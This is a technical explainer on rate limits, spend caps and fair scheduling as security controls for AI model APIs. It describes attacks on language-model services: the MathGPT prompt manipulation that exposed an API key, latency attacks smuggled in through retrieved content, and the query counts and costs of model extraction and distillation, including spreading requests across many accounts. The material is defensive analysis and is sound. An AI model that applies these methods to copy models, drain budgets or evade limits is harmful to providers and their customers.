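# Rate limiting as a security control for AI APIs: visibility, consistency and enforcement

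## What a rate limit is and what it protects on an AI service

A rate limit is a cap on how much one caller may use a computer service in a given period, such as 60 requests per minute. Companies that sell access to AI models put rate limits on their APIs, the interfaces through which a customer's program sends requests to a model and receives its output. Web services used rate limits long before language models existed, mostly to protect servers from overload. Each answer from an AI model uses the provider's computing time and can also help someone copy the model or find a way around its safeguards, so a cap on answers slows those efforts too. Most of what can go wrong with a rate limit comes from how it defines "how much" and "one caller".

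### One request, from program to model and back

Suppose a bookshop runs a program that drafts replies to customers' emails. For each email, the program sends a request to the AI provider over HTTP, the protocol of the web. The request contains the email, some instructions, the name of a model and an API key, which is a secret string that identifies the bookshop's account. The request first reaches a gateway, a server in front of the model that checks limits and admits or refuses requests. The gateway uses the key to find the bookshop's account and confirms that the account may use the model.

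The request then reaches the limiter, the part of the gateway that tracks usage. The limiter takes the bookshop's recent usage, adds an estimate for the new request, and compares the total with the bookshop's limit. If the total fits, the gateway passes the request to the machines that run the model. The model writes its reply, the limiter replaces its estimate with the actual usage, and the text goes back to the bookshop. If the total does not fit, the gateway returns a short error with the HTTP status code 429, "Too Many Requests", and the model never runs. The check comes before the model because running the model can be expensive, and refusing a request costs the provider almost nothing.

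Several limits usually apply at once, and a customer is restricted as soon as one runs out. AI providers count text tokens as well as requests. A text token is the unit in which language models read and write, often a short piece of a word. Text tokens track the work involved much better than requests do, since one request may hold a single question and another a long report. In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, a customer has a limit of 20 requests and 150,000 text tokens per minute. Twenty tiny requests would reach the request limit with nearly all the text tokens unused. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists three caps for each model, and the standard caps for Claude Fable 5.2 start at 4,000 requests, 500,000 input text tokens and 100,000 output text tokens per minute.

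A rate limiter counts usage against an identity called the limit key, which might be an API key, a user, an organisation or a network address. Anthropic counts by organisation. OpenAI counts by organisation and by project within it, and says it does not count by user. *Input threats*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), suggests using the network address or a device fingerprint when a service has no reliable identity to count against. The network address is a weak substitute because callers can easily forge it, as the security site APIsecurity.io warns in *API 04:2023 — Unlimited Resource Consumption*.

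The provider counts all of the bookshop's requests together, so if one visitor to its website floods the reply program with messages, the gateway soon refuses requests made for every other visitor too. For this reason, OpenAI advises developers to set daily, weekly or monthly usage limits for individual users. A well-run application therefore has two limiters with different limit keys, one at the provider and one in the application.

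### Spend caps and concurrency limits

A spend cap limits how much money an account may spend in a billing period. Anthropic sets monthly caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 on its three standard customer tiers. An organisation that reaches its cap loses API access until the first day of the next month, unless it obtains a higher limit sooner. These refusals also have status 429, so a client that receives this code may have to wait a few seconds or several weeks.

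A concurrency limit caps the number of requests in progress at the same moment. The difference from a rate limit becomes clear when replies are slow. At 60 requests per minute, about two requests are in progress at any time if each reply takes two seconds, and 300 if each takes five minutes. Anthropic applies a similar limit to its batch service, which handles bulk jobs that can wait. The queue can hold at most 200,000 to 500,000 requests, depending on the tier, and each request counts toward the limit until the model has processed it.

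None of these caps guarantees service. Anthropic describes its limits as maximum allowed usage, not guaranteed minimums. When a model is overloaded, OpenAI returns a different status, 503, which reflects the condition of its own machines, not the caller's usage.

### What a rate limit does not check

A rate limit restricts only how much a caller uses the service. The limiter will pass a single request for instructions that the provider prohibits, but it may block the five-thousandth harmless request in a minute. Authentication establishes who is calling, content filtering examines what a request or reply contains, and account suspension withdraws access altogether, normally because of something the customer did. *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them from the American non-profit MITRE, lists identity checks, content guardrails and query limits as separate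 entries.

These controls still depend on one another. Without authentication, a limiter has no dependable limit key. OWASP also calls for logging every breach of a limit and, where warranted, investigating it, which can lead to suspension. But a caller who has only exceeded a rate limit can return when the allowance refills, with no judgement about their conduct, while a suspended caller stays blocked at any request volume until the provider lifts the suspension.

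### Four purposes, four numbers

OpenAI says its rate limits protect against abuse, give all customers fair access and control the total load on its machines. Anthropic cites misuse, capacity, fair distribution and the prevention of accidental overspending. These reasons cover four purposes: capacity, fair sharing, cost and security. Providers tend to present them together, which obscures the fact that they can require quite different limits.

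Take an imaginary service with 100 customers whose machines can answer 6,000 requests per minute.

- **Capacity** calls for a cap of 6,000 per minute on all customers together. How they divide it makes no difference to the machines.
- **Fair sharing** calls for 60 per minute each, if everyone is busy at once. (They seldom are, so the provider could allow more.)
- **Cost** depends on the customer. One with a budget of $500 a month, at two cents per request, can afford 25,000 requests a month, which averages out at little more than one every two minutes.
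- **Security** depends on the attack. OWASP works through an attack that needs 10,000 queries. At 60 per minute the attacker finishes in under three hours. To stretch the attack to about a week, the limit has to come down to one per minute.

Few paying customers would accept a limit of one request per minute, so the provider will probably set the limit near the fair-sharing number. That limit will work well as a capacity control but poorly as a security control.

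The gap is wider at commercial scale. Anthropic's standard limits allow 4,000 requests per minute for Claude Fable 5.2, so the attacker could send 10,000 very short queries in two and a half minutes. If each answer is 250 text tokens long, the cap on output raises that to 25 minutes. Limits of this size can keep a service running and divide it among customers, but on their own they would not delay the attacker long enough for anyone to notice. Anthropic's lower starting limits for new organisations look more like a security control, and Anthropic describes them as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse.

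### The threats

Four kinds of misuse recur in the security literature, and each needs volume to succeed or to do serious damage.

- In **model extraction**, someone uses a model's answers to copy its behaviour, its parameters or its training data; this includes unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another.
- In **repeated attempts to obtain prohibited output**, an attacker varies a forbidden request until some version gets past the safeguards.
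- In **exhaustion of capacity or money**, an attacker floods a service until it slows or fails, or until the bill becomes unbearable, which OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* calls "denial of wallet".
- In the **use of stolen keys**, a thief runs requests on someone else's account, and a limit bounds the loss until the owner notices.

Attackers don't need much skill to exhaust an AI service's resources. MITRE's *Excessive Queries* describes attackers who automate large numbers of ordinary, simple queries, which cause damage through automatic scaling and pay-per-use billing. An adversary can also craft inputs that demand heavy and useless computation, according to MITRE's *Denial of AI Service*. A limiter that counts only requests will catch the large volume of simple queries but may miss a few computationally heavy ones.

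One case in ATLAS combines two of these threats. In January 2023 Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp tested MathGPT, a public application that used the language model GPT-3 to turn mathematics questions into code and then ran the code. Stumpp manipulated the prompt to obtain the application's API key and to carry out a denial-of-service attack. According to MITRE, Stumpp could have used up the application's whole query budget or brought the application down. The attack was an exercise, and the developers replaced the key afterwards.

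Rate limiting on AI services differs from older uses in that it protects against experimentation by attackers. OWASP treats this as the main purpose of rate limiting on an AI system, with stability and cost control as additional benefits, and acknowledges that a limit slows such attacks but does not stop them.

### How security standards classify the control

Two OWASP lists and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue cover rate limits. The OWASP lists rank weaknesses, so they include missing rate limits. ATLAS also catalogues defences, and rate limiting is one of them.

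The older OWASP list concerns APIs in general. Its fourth entry, API4:2023, is "unrestricted resource consumption", which Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Unrestricted Resource Consumption?* explains as an API's failure to limit a client's use of processing power, memory, storage or network bandwidth. The 2019 edition called this entry "Lack of Resources and Rate Limiting". ThreatX's *Unrestricted Resource Consumption* (2023) considers the two entries basically the same, except that the newer one has a title that names the consequence and includes more remedies, such as caps on running time and memory. The 2023 edition is still current. OWASP's Top 10 for 2025 is its general list, not the one for APIs, as *Issue 284* of the APIsecurity.io newsletter points out.

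The current edition of OWASP's list of risks for applications built on language models, published in August 2026, moved "unbounded consumption" from tenth place to sixth (OWASP, 2026). The entry covers applications that allow excessive and uncontrolled use of a model, resulting in loss of service, ruinous costs or a cloned model. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's advice includes quotas on the requests a single source may make in a given time.

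The entry's emphasis has changed along with its rank. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), it now centres on cost asymmetry, meaning that an attacker can trigger very expensive computation for almost nothing. It calls for spending caps, automatic cut-offs for AI agents, and controls that take account of text tokens. Invicti says request counts alone are no longer enough. The ranking gives three-quarters of its weight to a vote among practitioners and the rest to 7,714 recorded incidents, so the new rank does not measure how often such attacks happen.

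The relevant defence in the July 2026 release of MITRE's ATLAS is AML.M0004, "Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate". A rate limit alone may leave total volume high, since even one request per minute permits more than half a million requests a year. MITRE therefore recommends short-term limits on rate, bursts and concurrency together with longer-term quotas, and tells operators to watch for callers who evade them by spreading requests, rotating accounts or using stolen credentials. MITRE also notes that query limits may do nothing against attacks that need few requests or that run against an offline copy of a model. HITRUST, a body that certifies organisations' security, has likewise drafted a requirement for AI systems to cap both the total number of calls per user and their rate.

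### Visibility, consistency and enforcement

All of this guidance tells a provider to have a limit. Whether the limit works depends on three further properties.

*Visibility* means that the caller can know the rule. A limit is published if the caller can find out its amount, unit, period and limit key before reaching it. A limit is hidden if the provider enforces it while withholding its amount, its unit or its existence. Real limits often fall between the two, because the caller knows that a limit exists but not exactly where it lies. For example, OpenAI may refuse a customer who is within both the request cap and the text-token cap because the customer's traffic grew too quickly. In its documentation, OpenAI gives a rule of thumb (traffic above a million input text tokens per minute should grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes) and notes that the exact threshold varies with the model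 and with traffic.

*Consistency* means that the same usage gets the same result at every server and entry point, at any time. If a provider runs ten gateways and each keeps its own count, a limit of 60 requests per minute admits anything from 60 to 600, depending on how the requests are spread across the gateways. Two services can have different limits without being inconsistent if the provider states a separate rule for each, as Anthropic does in the documentation for its batch service.

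*Enforcement* means that the rule holds in practice. It can fail through overshoot, where the gateway admits usage beyond the intended limit because the count was late, split or wrong. It can also fail through false refusal, where the gateway rejects a legitimate request although the caller was within the stated limit or was doing nothing abusive. Enforcement can fail even when the count is correct. A provider may publish a limit of 60 requests per minute, count requests identically on every server, and still admit 1,200 a minute from one person with twenty accounts.

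## How requests and text tokens are counted over time

A limit of "100 requests per minute" doesn't specify when each minute begins or whether unused requests carry over to the next. Rate limiters settle these questions with a few standard algorithms, which differ in the largest burst they allow. AI services must also decide what to count, because two requests to the same model can differ by a factor of thousands in the computation they require, and the total for a request isn't known until the model has finished answering.

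### Four counting algorithms

A fixed-window limiter divides time into equal blocks, such as clock minutes. For each caller, it stores the start of the current block and the number of requests so far. When a request arrives, the limiter resets the count to zero if a new block has begun. If the count is below the limit (100 here), it admits the request and adds one to the count. Otherwise it refuses the request.

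Callers can exploit the reset by sending a burst of requests on either side of it. For example, a caller can send 100 requests at 12:00:58 and another 100 at 12:01:01. Each batch stays within the limit for its own block, but the service admits 200 requests in three seconds. A caller who knows when the count resets can repeat this every two minutes.

A rolling-window limiter keeps the time of every request it admitted in the last 60 seconds. When a new request arrives, the limiter deletes entries older than 60 seconds, counts the rest, and admits the request only if fewer than 100 remain. No 60-second period can then contain more than 100 admitted requests, whenever it starts. A caller can still send all 100 requests in one second and then have to wait almost a minute to send another. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) adds a minimum gap between requests from the same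 caller to limit such bursts.

A token bucket limiter gives each caller a balance of credits. The balance grows at a steady rate *r* until it reaches a capacity *b*, and every request spends some of it. The limiter doesn't need a running clock for each caller, because it can work out the growth when the next request arrives:

```
when a request of cost c arrives:
    now     = current time
    credits = min(b, credits + r * (now - last))
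    last    = now
    if credits >= c:
        credits = credits - c
        admit the request
    else:
        refuse the request
```

In any interval of length *t*, a caller can use at most *b* + *rt* credits, because the balance starts at no more than *b*, refilling adds at most *rt*, and the balance never drops below zero. With a capacity of 100 and a refill of 100 per minute, a caller can send at most 105 requests in three seconds, compared with the 200 that the fixed window admitted. Over a whole minute, a caller who starts with a full bucket can send up to 200. An operator who wants no more than 100 requests in any minute has to choose a capacity and a per-minute refill that add up to 100, such as 10 and 90.

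Anthropic uses token buckets and warns customers that it might enforce 60 requests per minute as one request per second, which amounts to a very small bucket capacity. Under such a rule, a customer who sends ten requests at once will have some refused, even if they are far below 60 for the minute.

The last of the four, the concurrency limiter, counts requests in progress. It adds an entry to a list when a request starts, removes the entry when the request ends, and refuses new requests while the list is full. Each entry has a timestamp and expires on its own, because the entry for a request that never reports its end, perhaps after a server crash, would otherwise take up a place forever.

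Guan also worked out how much memory each method needs for a million callers. The table lists these figures with the most requests each method admits in any 60 seconds under a limit of 100 per minute.

| Method | Memory per caller | Memory for a million callers | Most admitted in any 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 16 bytes | 16 MB | 200 |
| Rolling window | 800 bytes | 800 MB | 100 |
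| Token bucket, capacity 100 | 16 bytes | 16 MB | 200 |
| Concurrency limiter, 50 at once | 800 bytes | 800 MB | depends on how long requests take |

These sizes cover only the stored numbers, and a real database adds overhead. The rolling window needs eight bytes for every request the limit allows, so its memory grows with the limit. At 4,000 requests per minute, Anthropic's entry-level limit for its newest models, a million callers would need 32 GB. A rolling window over text tokens would need about twice that, because it has to store each request's size as well as its time. Guan still prefers the rolling window for its precision.

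In an attack that lasts hours, the number of requests an attacker can send depends almost entirely on the permitted rate and hardly at all on the choice of algorithm. Over a day, a limit of 100 per minute admits about 144,000 requests under a fixed or rolling window and 144,100 under the token bucket. The algorithm does affect how heavily a burst can load the machines.

### Why a request is a poor unit

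Counting requests works reasonably well when they all cost about the same, but the cost of requests to a language model varies widely. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input text tokens and $20 per million output text tokens. A question of 50 text tokens with an answer of 50 costs $0.0012. A prompt of 900,000 text tokens, which fits within the model's maximum, costs $3.60 for the input alone. The second request costs 3,000 times as much as the first, but a request counter counts them equally.

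Output takes more computing resources than input because a model can process all the text tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to write its answer one text token at a time (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024, *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*). A limiter that weights input and output equally will therefore underestimate the load from callers who ask for long answers.

In *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits*, Kosorin, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) test a customer-side throttle that counts only requests. They built a mock AI service that accepted 60 requests and 12,000 text tokens per second, and sent it prompts of 400 text tokens. The service reached its token limit at about 30 requests per second, so the throttle, which was set at 60, never took effect. The service refused 41.1% of requests with the throttle and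 41.3% without it.

Text tokens are a better unit than requests, but their rate doesn't show how much memory a request uses. While a model works on a request, it keeps intermediate results in memory for every text token it has read or written. *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms* (Cunningham, 2026) gives the size of these results as tens of kilobytes to several megabytes per text token, depending on the model. At 100 kilobytes per text token, a conversation of 100,000 text tokens occupies 10 GB for as long as the request runs. A few such conversations can fill a machine's memory even at a low rate of text tokens per minute. Cunningham proposes giving each customer separate allowances for text tokens per second, memory and requests in progress.

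### Charging for an answer of unknown length

When a limiter decides on a request, it can measure only the input. The length of the answer depends partly on chance, because the model picks each text token at random from a set of likely ones and stops when it picks an end marker. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) tested this by generating 100 answers to each of 1,000 real prompts. For the average prompt, the 99th-percentile answer was 10.77 times as long as the median answer. The longest tenth of the answers accounted for 35.7% of all the text. Even a limiter that perfectly forecast the typical length would often be badly wrong about a single answer.

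The cautious approach is to reserve the maximum. Callers usually specify the longest answer they will accept, in a setting often called `max_tokens`, and the limiter counts that full length against the limit at the start. Usage can't exceed the limit, but false refusals become common. Suppose a customer may use 400,000 output text tokens per minute and sets a maximum of 8,000 per answer. The limiter will admit 50 requests. If the answers are 500 text tokens long, those requests will use only 25,000 text tokens, when the limit had room for 800 requests.

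Refunding the unused part when the answer is complete solves most of this problem. Kosorin and colleagues measured the effect with a program that a company runs itself to keep its applications within a provider's cap. In one test, the answers varied randomly in length, and the team counted the requests that the mock service refused, since a refusal meant that the program had let too much through.

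- When the program charged only an estimate based on the input, the service refused 39.0% of requests.
- When it charged the estimate and corrected it after each answer, refusals fell to 6.0%, and the applications used 95% of the cap.
- When it reserved the maximum and refunded the rest, refusals fell to 3.6%, with 94% of the cap in use. Without the refund, the applications used only 74%.

Reservation with a refund appears to have almost no drawback in this test, but the test used only quick answers. The mock service replied within 150 milliseconds and counted usage in one-second windows, which is equivalent to replying within nine seconds in a one-minute window. An answer that took several minutes would hold its reservation the whole time, and the refund would come too late for other requests in the same window to use.

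Wong (2026), in *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission for LLM APIs with Stochastic Token Consumption*, argues that planning for worst-case token use wastes capacity, while planning for average use requires another safeguard against a rare, very long answer. He proposes a controller that decides what to offer customers based on expected use, then separately checks that the maximum use would still fit in the remaining capacity.

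OpenAI counts either the maximum answer length or an estimate based on the number of characters in the request against a customer's token limit, whichever is larger. It doesn't mention crediting back unused tokens, and it advises customers to set the maximum close to the length they expect. With a limit of 150,000 text tokens per minute and short prompts, a customer who leaves the maximum at 4,000 can get 37 answers a minute. Lowering the maximum to 300 allows 500 answers a minute, even though the answers may be identical.

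Anthropic estimates the input when a request arrives and corrects the figure while the request runs. It counts output only as the model produces it and ignores the maximum, so customers aren't penalized for setting a high one. This removes the false refusals caused by reservation, but the limiter detects excessive output late. For example, a bucket with 100,000 output credits might admit 200 requests within one second, each of which goes on to produce 4,000 text tokens. If the provider lets all the answers finish, they use 800,000 text tokens and can push the balance as low as −700,000. The bound of *b* + *rt* then fails, because the balance can drop below zero. The caller must then wait about seven minutes at a refill of 100,000 per minute, so the long-run average still holds, but the machines have to handle the burst in the meantime.

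Some gateways count text tokens only after the answer is complete. The documentation for *ai-rate-limiting*, a component of the open-source gateway Apache APISIX, includes an example with a limit of 100 text tokens per minute. A request that uses 279 goes through, and the gateway then applies the limit by diverting the next request to another model. This method is simple and uses exact figures, and the error is small for an ordinary customer. But a caller who sends a thousand requests at once could have all of them admitted before the first answer is counted.

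### Requests that are expensive by design

Attackers can exploit the gap between what a limiter counts and how much computation a request takes. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks in which one request of normal appearance and size causes an unusual amount of computation, so filters on the rate and size of requests often let it through. In one of these attacks, on a model that "reasons" in writing before it answers, a single innocent-looking prompt reportedly led to tens of thousands of text tokens of reasoning.

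A limit on text tokens helps only if it applies at the right point. In their survey, Gu and colleagues distinguish caps on the work that enters a resource-intensive stage from caps on the results that leave it. A service that cuts every answer to 500 text tokens caps only the results, so if the model first reasons for 30,000 text tokens, the provider still pays for them. Their general remedy is a work budget for each resource-intensive stage, which the system enforces before the stage begins. They acknowledge that such budgets have a drawback, because some legitimate requests need a lot of work.

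The attacker does not have to be the account holder. Many applications feed the model outside web pages or documents, and Gu and colleagues list such retrieved content as one route for these attacks. The company that runs the application then pays for the extra usage. A limit on the company's account caps the bill, but it also lets the attacker use up the company's allowance and shut out its real users.

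### Current rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic caps input and output separately, so very long prompts can't use up the output allowance. For Claude Opus 5.5, the entry tier's limits per minute are 4,000 requests, 2 million input text tokens and 400,000 output text tokens.

Anthropic's input limit doesn't count text tokens that the model reads from a cache. Many applications send the same long opening with every request, such as a set of instructions or a reference document. The provider can store the processed form of that opening and reuse it, a technique called prompt caching. In Anthropic's example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input text tokens per minute and a cache rate of 80% can process 10 million per minute, because only 2 million of them count. If a share *h* of the input comes from the cache, the effective limit is the stated limit divided by (1 − *h*), so a cache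 rate of 95% would raise the same customer's effective limit to 40 million.

Anthropic also discounts cached input, charging $0.20 per million text tokens to read Opus 5.5 input from the cache, one-twentieth of the normal price. If prices are a fair guide to computing costs, exempting cached input from the rate limit makes sense for managing capacity. But the exemption weakens the limit as a security control, because someone who resends a prompt of 10,000 text tokens and changes only the last 200 uses up just 200 per attempt after the first. A limit of 500,000 input text tokens per minute, the entry-level figure for Claude Fable 5.2, then allows 2,500 attempts a minute instead of 50. The output limit of 100,000 text tokens per minute would stop this caller first unless the answers averaged 40 text tokens or fewer.

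Anthropic also limits how fast usage may grow, with what it calls ramp limits. Each minute, an organisation may use up to its highest per-minute usage in the recent past plus a fixed step:

```
ramp limit = min(rate limit, max(starting amount, recent peak + step))
```

The ramp limit falls again after a quieter period, but never below the starting amount. It applies to input and output separately, and text tokens read from the cache don't count towards it. The starting amount and the step vary by model and can change. For example, if the starting amount is 100,000 output text tokens, the step is 50,000 and the rate limit is 400,000, an organisation that has been idle can use 100,000 in the first minute, 150,000 in the second and the full 400,000 in the seventh.

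The ramp limit protects the machines from sudden surges but does little against a thief with a stolen key. Over those seven minutes the thief gets 1.75 million text tokens, compared with the 2.8 million that the rate limit alone would have allowed. The difference is $21 at Opus 5.5 prices. If the owner's traffic has recently been heavy, the ramp limit doesn't slow the thief at all.

OpenAI can set limits per day as well as per minute, and it describes a single allowance for text tokens, while Anthropic has two. OpenAI counts failed requests toward the per-minute limit, so a program that keeps resending a refused request stays blocked for longer. It measures its queue for bulk jobs in input text tokens, which it counts when a job is submitted, while Anthropic counts requests.

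OpenAI limits growth by percentage. Under its rule of thumb of 50% every 15 minutes, a customer needs six increases, or an hour and a half, to go from 1 million to 10 million input text tokens per minute. This favours customers who are already large, because a customer at 10 million may add 5 million at once, while a customer at 1 million may add half a million. Under Anthropic's rule, both could add the same amount.

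### Which limit binds first

When several limits apply at once, the type of work determines which one a customer reaches. The number of requests a customer can send per minute is the smallest of three figures: the request limit, the input limit divided by the uncached input per request, and the output limit divided by the output per request. The table applies this to hypothetical workloads under Anthropic's entry-tier limits for Claude Opus 5.5.

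| Workload | Uncached input per request | Output per request | Input limit allows | Output limit allows | Requests per minute | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting short messages | 200 | 5 | 10,000 | 80,000 | 4,000 | requests |
| Bookshop replies, no caching | 1,500 | 250 | 1,333 | 1,600 | 1,333 | input |
| Bookshop replies, instructions cached | 300 | 250 | 6,667 | 1,600 | 1,600 | output |
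| Summarising long reports | 100,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 400 | 20 | input |

Caching cuts the bookshop's input that counts toward the limit by four-fifths but allows only 20% more replies, because the bookshop then reaches the output limit first. With mixed traffic, monitoring a single limit is not enough. In another test, Kosorin and colleagues combined one customer with long prompts and two with short ones. Even with their control program, 46% of the remaining refusals came from the request cap and 54% from the cap on text tokens.

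Over a month, the spend cap restricts usage far more than any of these rate limits. The bookshop's cached replies cost about two-thirds of a cent each, so the entry tier's monthly cap of $500 covers about 77,600 of them. That is fewer than two per minute over a 30-day month, while the rate limits allow 1,600 per minute.

On the entry tier, a customer or thief who runs Opus 5.5 at the full output rate spends $8 a minute (400,000 text tokens at $20 per million) and reaches the $500 cap in 62.5 minutes. Input at the full uncached rate costs another $8 a minute, which halves the time. Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much per text token but has a quarter of the output allowance, so its output alone takes 125 minutes to reach the cap. The next table shows the Opus 5.5 figures for output alone on all three standard tiers.

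| Tier | Monthly spend cap | Output text tokens per minute | Cost per minute | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 400,000 | $8 | 62.5 minutes |
| Build | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | $20 | 50 minutes |
| Scale | $200,000 | 2,000,000 | $40 | 5,000 minutes (about three and a half days) |

The spend cap is therefore the stronger protection against stolen keys on the two lower tiers, because it limits the loss to $500 or $1,000 even if nobody is watching. On the highest tier, a thief could use a key at the maximum rate over a long weekend without reaching the cap, so the owner has to notice the theft some other way or set a lower cap.

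Once reached, the cap also blocks legitimate requests. An attacker who can trigger expensive requests through a company's public application can use up the month's budget in an hour and put the application out of service until the next month. Anthropic lets customers divide their organisation into workspaces with their own spend and rate limits, and OpenAI offers spend limits for separate projects. A company that puts its public application in its own workspace can at least prevent such an attack from disrupting its other systems.

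### Sharing capacity without fixed caps

A fixed cap blocks requests even when the provider's machines are idle. The alternative is to queue requests and choose fairly whose to serve next. Network engineers have done this with data packets for decades, but their methods require knowing each packet's length in advance. Sheng and colleagues adapted the idea to language models in the Virtual Token Counter, presented at the OSDI conference in 2024.

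The scheduler keeps a counter of the service each client has received, measured in weighted text tokens. In the experiments, each input token counted as one unit and each output token as two. When a machine has room, the scheduler takes the oldest waiting request from the client with the lowest counter and adds the units for its input to that counter. It then adds the units for output as the model writes, so it doesn't need to predict an answer's length, and a long answer moves the client's next request further back. When an idle client returns, the scheduler raises its counter to the lowest among the waiting clients. Clients therefore can't save up unused capacity, which a token bucket allows to some extent.

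Sheng and colleagues proved a bound on the unfairness. If two clients both have requests waiting throughout some period, the service they receive in that period differs by at most

```
2 × max(input weight × longest input, output weight × M)
```

where *M* is the number of text tokens that fit into the machine's memory at once. In their main experiments *M* was 10,000, so the gap could never exceed 40,000 units, the equivalent of 20,000 output text tokens, whether the clients competed for a minute or a day. They also proved that no scheduler can guarantee less than half this gap if it always fills the available memory and never interrupts a running request (given that output weighs more than input).

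A ten-minute test using real traffic from 27 clients compared the Virtual Token Counter scheduler with ordinary request limits. A limit of five requests per minute gave the most even service of all the methods, but the machine handled 340 text tokens per second, compared with 779 under the scheduler. Raising the limit to 30 requests per minute increased the rate to 747 tokens per second but made service nearly as uneven as with no limits.

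A scheduler of this kind is excellent for managing capacity and sharing it fairly, but it offers almost no protection against the other threats. When few customers are active, someone trying to copy the model may get nearly all the capacity. The scheduler never refuses a request because a customer has sent too many, so it doesn't enforce a query budget or limit anyone's bill. A provider that adopts fair scheduling still needs caps for security and cost, though it no longer has to set them at the level needed for fair sharing.

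Later papers mostly question which unit fairness should be measured in. With prompt caching, a machine runs faster when it groups requests that share a cached opening, but always doing so can leave other clients waiting. The scheduler in *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) uses the cache while keeping a fairness guarantee, and achieved up to 2.87 times the throughput of the Virtual Token Counter. *Equinox* (2025) points out that two clients can receive the same number of text tokens and still be treated unequally if one sends many short requests and the other a few long ones. It keeps two counters per client, one for the service the user experiences, including delay, and one for machine use. *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* (2026) instead limits how much requests that run together may differ in the resources they consume.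 A version for answers of unknown length relies on the progress it observes.

Companies face the same problem when several of their own applications share one provider's cap. Kosorin and colleagues calculated what share of each limit an application used, and measured the application by the largest of those shares. With simple retries, the application with long prompts got 1.76 times its fair share, and the two with short prompts got about half of theirs. With the researchers' program, the long-prompt application got 0.99 times its fair share and the other two got about 0.80.

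Text tokens seem an even less adequate measure for AI agents, which call a model repeatedly to complete a task. Each call waits for the one before it, so small delays add up. Each text token also takes more resources to process as the agent's context grows. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, therefore measure fairness in time. They divide the time an agent spends waiting for and using the model by the time it would have needed alone, then adjust for how many others were sharing the machines. If three agents share one machine and a ten-minute job takes thirty minutes, the adjusted slowdown is 1, which is perfectly fair. Their scheduler, Duru, gives priority to the agents that have fallen furthest behind. Compared with existing systems, it reduced the adjusted slowdown at the 99th percentile by 44.4% on average, with throughput between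 91.8% and 127.4% of theirs.

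## How a limit slows model copying and repeated attack attempts

Model extraction and repeated attempts at prohibited output both usually take many queries. A rate limit caps the number of queries an attacker can make, so it stops only attacks that need more than the cap allows. Some attacks need a single query and others need billions, so a limit that stops one may have no effect on another.

### Time to finish and harvest before removal

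Suppose an attack needs *N* answers, and the attacker has *m* accounts, each with a limit of *r* requests per minute. Together the accounts collect *mr* answers per minute, so the attack takes

```
T = N / (m × r)
```

minutes. With one account at 60 requests per minute, an attack that needs 100,000 answers takes almost 28 hours. With 20 accounts it takes 83 minutes. At 4,000 requests per minute, Anthropic's entry-level limit for its newest models, one account finishes in 25 minutes. (An initial burst shortens these times slightly.)

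The delay helps only if the provider uses it to find the attacker. Suppose the provider closes the accounts *d* minutes after the attack begins. A token bucket with capacity *b* admits at most *b* + *rd* requests in that time, so the attacker's harvest is

```
H ≤ m × (b + r × d)
```

The table works this out for a burst allowance of 100 requests.

| Accounts | Requests per minute | Delay until removal | Largest harvest |
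|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 24 hours | 86,500 |
| 1 | 60 | 12 hours | 43,300 |
| 1 | 30 | 24 hours | 43,300 |
| 20 | 60 | 24 hours | 1,730,000 |
| 1 | 4,000 | 24 hours | 5,760,100 |

Halving the detection delay has the same effect as halving the rate, because both halve *rd*. Either change cuts the harvest almost in half when the burst *b* is small, as it is here, but doesn't help much when *b* is large, because the attacker gets the burst anyway. A lower rate restricts all honest customers all the time, while faster detection affects only those the provider suspects.

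### How many queries each kind of copying needs

Early model extraction attacks targeted small classifiers, which sort inputs into a few categories. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied four such models on commercial services run by Amazon and BigML, using 650 to 4,013 queries for each. Simple models have few unknown numbers to work out, and an API that returns precise confidence scores reveals a lot about the model with each answer. No plausible limit would have prevented this, because stretching 650 queries over a month would require a limit of less than one query per hour.

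Language models have far too many parameters to recover them all this way, but in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models. This layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible text token. The queries cost less than $20, and they estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. A monthly spend cap of $500 would have allowed the $20 attack 25 times. OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs. Many providers have since restricted access to token probabilities because of the extraction risk, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). Limiting the number of answers was a weaker remedy here than reducing the information in each one.

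Distillation needs an answer for every training example. The attacker in *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) uses 10,000 prompts. If the answers average 1,000 text tokens, they cost $200 at Claude Opus 5.5 prices and take 25 minutes at the entry tier's output limit, so neither the rate limit nor the $500 monthly spend cap stops a single account. A million such answers would cost $20,000. The rate limit would let one entry-tier account collect them in under two days, but the spend cap would stretch the project to 40 months. The spend cap therefore slows large-scale distillation far more than the rate limit does, but attackers can get around it by opening more accounts, as real distillation campaigns have done.

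The attacker also needs good prompts. Libon and colleagues separate the query budget, the total number of requests, from the data budget, the number of different prompts available. Rate limits affect only the query budget. Writing thousands of prompts that draw out useful answers takes a lot of work, and an attacker with few of them may use spare queries to repeat them.

### Recovering training data

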